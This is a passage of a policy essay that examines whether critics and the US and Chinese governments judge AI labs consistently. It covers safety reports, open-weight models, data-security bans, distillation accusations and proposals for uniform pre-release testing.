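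Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI before release. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story. But if the report is right, the British parliamentarians who earlier criticized Google for giving UK AISI a model late have at least as good a reason to write to Anthropic.

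### Open weights

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given the main argument for treating open-weight models more strictly. As Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarizes it, a developer that releases its weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. It also gives up the two protections that the leading labs now say they need, filters and security against weight theft, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without filters.

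None of this depends on the developer's country, so Meta and Mistral should have faced the same charge as DeepSeek, but they did not. Meta's Llama did almost as badly as DeepSeek's R1 in Cisco's jailbreak test, but the headlines were about R1. Mistral came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index, but we have seen no government warn the public about its weights.

The prediction fits the individual critics of Kimi K3 better, as several of them objected to open weights in general, but it fits the Trump administration poorly. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that the administration favors open models as long as American companies provide them.

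In late July 2026, companies led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed it and that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. Days earlier, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as united in warning officials about such models.

Amodei then explained his position in a post for Anthropic, calling for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". This standard is based on capability and treats every country's labs alike. Quartz (2026) quotes him calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he also wrote that open weights mattered far less than an "authoritarian state" supporting Chinese companies' copying of American models. That concern is about who gains power from a model, so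 it would apply equally to a Chinese model with excellent safeguards.

China Daily describes unevenness in the other direction, saying that the voluntary testing framework American officials and companies finalized in August 2026 exempts Chinese open-weight models. For anyone worried about releases that can't be reversed, this is backwards, because those models most need testing before release. The exemption may exist simply because a voluntary agreement with American companies can't bind a Chinese lab like Moonshot. The administration has kept the framework private, so outsiders can't easily check.

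### Data and Chinese law

The most forceful official use of the data argument is a US Department of Homeland Security order, made public on 19 October 2026, requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) reports that the department, like earlier critics, warned that the Chinese government could access sensitive data on DeepSeek's servers.

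That is a sound reason to keep the app off government computers. But IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* reports that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, which need not send any data to China. The department also said that the models themselves may contain malware or security flaws, which might be a reason to cover those products. However, it cited research that found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and those are weak evidence about the model weights.

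The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, although Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are also subject to Chinese law. The department may have started with the best-known company, and other restrictions may follow. If data is the only concern, the current order is too broad, because it seems to cover privately run copies of DeepSeek's models, and also too narrow, because it leaves out comparable companies.

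American law can create a similar worry abroad. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 revealed a "kill switch" for American models. Foreign companies that depend on these models now have to consider whether Washington might cut off their access. That risk isn't evidence that Anthropic tests its models badly, just as the data argument isn't evidence of how well DeepSeek tests its own.

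### Regulation at home and the chance of an answer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failing grades, but also gave a reason for judging Chinese labs less harshly. It cautioned that it had scored them on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because China already regulates advanced AI.

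Following Chinese regulations doesn't excuse a lab from testing for dangerous capabilities, because the regulations cover different risks. War on the Rocks describes a Chinese standard, TC260-003, under which developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. The standard also specifies how a model should respond to sensitive questions. In practice, it keeps out material that the Communist Party finds inconvenient. A lab can follow these rules closely and still not know whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

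Critics also have limited time and may prefer to focus on labs that are likely to respond. PauseAI UK used similar reasoning when it chose a nearby target. xAI began publishing model cards after the criticism of Grok 4, which supports this strategy.

But the same reasoning should lead critics to press Chinese labs more than they do. Moonshot answered Mindgard's warnings about its models after the BBC asked for comment, and DeepSeek eventually published safety results for R1. Critics who assume these companies will ignore questions can't know that without asking. We think a campaign group can reasonably protest outside the nearest office, but researchers and journalists who contact labs by email have little excuse for leaving out the Chinese ones.

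### Explanations that do not justify a difference

Labs compete with the companies they criticize. Axios notes that closed-model labs benefit from more scrutiny of open weights. David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, is among the critics who see a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The American Conservative called Anthropic's approach "a familiar monopoly strategy". A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use the Frontier Model Forum, which they set up with Microsoft to advance safety research, to share information about Chinese companies copying their models.

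Commercial interest predicts some of this well, but not all of it. Google and OpenAI signed Huang's letter although both depend on selling access to closed models. Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. The bill would presumably have applied to Anthropic too. OpenAI backed a weaker version. Amodei also said that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments, which suggests that keeping customers away from Moonshot was not his only aim. A competitor's interest is a reason to check its claims, but some of them hold up, as Marks's claim about xAI's missing card did.

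Governments may treat labs differently to protect their own country's lead in AI. MacCarthy reports that the State Department told embassies around the world to publicize the dangers of Chinese models, and compares a possible ban to the high tariffs that protect American carmakers from Chinese electric cars. Global Times quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins" in AI. Someone who believes that will want to restrict both the use of Chinese models at home and foreigners' access to the best American ones, and Washington has moved toward both. That belief explains the pattern better than concern about safety reports does. A government may have good reasons to protect its lead, but those reasons don't make a competitor's release reckless.

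Language probably explains less of the difference than one might expect, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their main technical reports in English. Anyone who opened the V4 or K2 report could have looked for the safety section. Still, Clark may have overlooked DeepSeek's Chinese safety commitments in his answers to Congress because few people in Washington read such documents. Western organizations could also translate more of their own work into Chinese, as OpenAI and METR did with their reports on the Hugging Face attack, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.

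Elon Musk's fame attracts readers to any story about xAI. In its coverage of Grok 4, Fortune (2025) noted that he had called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation. His fame is no reason to judge xAI more harshly, but his past statements are a fair basis for criticism, much as a promise would be. His fame also can't fully explain the reaction to Grok 4, because he was just as famous a year later, when hardly anyone complained that Grok 4.5 had launched without a card.

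### Beijing's charge of double standards

The Chinese government has accused Washington of double standards several times, but mainly over distillation (training one model on another's output), not over missing safety reports.

On 27 July 2026, China's commerce ministry responded to a White House official's claim that Moonshot had copied Fable 5 to build K3. The ministry said that the American accusations "adopt double standards in practice" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused several Chinese labs of distillation on an "industrial scale". The next day, the ministry called the American approach "a classic example of double standards", as translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry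 Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It also described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide.

Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the American agencies accused Chinese companies of hiding their requests by spreading them across many routes, breaking the American companies' terms of use and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Global Times itself reported that the agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate.

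If those accusations are true, the two practices differ because Moonshot offers its weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access under terms that restrict what customers may do. The ministry would have a stronger case if it could show that American companies had broken a Chinese lab's terms. Its objection that some American terms are unfair, especially those that exclude whole countries, is a separate complaint.

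Beijing has a stronger case about K3. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3, and Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee that distillation was a serious problem but could not fully explain Chinese labs' progress, much of which came from their own innovations. Axios also notes that Anthropic is in an awkward position to accuse others, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

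The ministry has not been entirely consistent either. The Washington think tank FDD (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the ministry had met Chinese AI companies to discuss proposals for export controls on their models and tougher criminal penalties for distilling them. If distillation is a neutral technique that benefits developing countries, it is hard to see why distilling a Chinese model should be a crime.

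A commentary of 30 August argued that if an American company can define the rules, its competitors "will forever be placed on the 'unsafe' side of the line". It appeared on Yuyuan Tantian, a channel of the state broadcaster CCTV that ChinaTalk considers an authoritative voice for Beijing's views. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators disagreed about which meaning applied here. The ambiguity suits the argument, because American officials also move easily between safety and security.

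The commentary raises a fair concern about Anthropic, which both sells models and helps shape ideas about what makes them safe. But R1 also did poorly when researchers tested it with categories from the Chinese government's safety rules, so an unfair definition of safety does not explain that result.

American officials say they want equal treatment. Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Until officials write and publish some, nobody can tell whether they apply them equally.

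### How China treats foreign models

Just Security notes that the Chinese government's content review applies to both foreign and domestic developers, but MacCarthy reports that China has approved no American model. This doesn't prove discrimination, because American AI companies officially don't allow access from China. A rejected application from an American company would be better evidence if a similar Chinese model had passed.

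Chinese authorities long quietly tolerated researchers who used American models through overseas proxies. By July 2026 they had told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor users. Washington later made much the same argument against DeepSeek. Yet when the American order became public in October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). Both governments may be right to worry about surveillance, but Beijing can't consistently call the worry legitimate only when the software is American.

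MacCarthy writes that China is also moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, partly for fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. U.S. officials had similar fears about China when they restricted American labs' models. Neither policy depends on how carefully a lab tests its models.

### Unfair criticism and unsafe releases

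Even if every charge of double standards were correct, that would not make any model safer. The weak safeguards on Moonshot's K3 and the lateness of Google's report are safety lapses regardless of how Washington treats Moonshot or whether anyone asked DeepSeek for a report.

The blog flyingpenguin argues that critics of DeepSeek's jailbreaks focus on theoretical dangers and neglect harms that AI has already caused, and that people should judge systems regardless of origin. We agree that origin shouldn't matter, but critics who wait for documented harm before objecting to an open-weight model will be too late to stop its release. The unfairness the blog describes is a reason to test Western models just as hard, not to excuse R1.

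A critic who accepts this should say which reason they rely on and then look for labs in other countries that fit it. A critic of broken promises should write to Z.ai and Mistral as well as Google, and a critic of open weights who names DeepSeek should also name Meta. Before publishing an article about a missing safety report, a journalist could spend an hour or two checking the most similar foreign release from the same month. A critic who is really concerned about data or national power should say so and not call the lab reckless.

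Just Security proposes that the United States test all models for hacking, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, and allow only those that pass onto the market. MacCarthy suggests enforcing such a rule on open-weight models through their distributors, such as cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face, which would host a foreign open model only after it had passed the same tests that apply to American models.

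We think this is better than a ban on Chinese models, because a lab could get its model approved by making it safer. But it would work less well than the proposals imply. Just Security says regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. With an open-weight model, though, they could only stop approved companies from hosting it, so testing would have to happen before the weights went online anywhere. For Chinese models, that would require cooperation from Chinese labs or their government.
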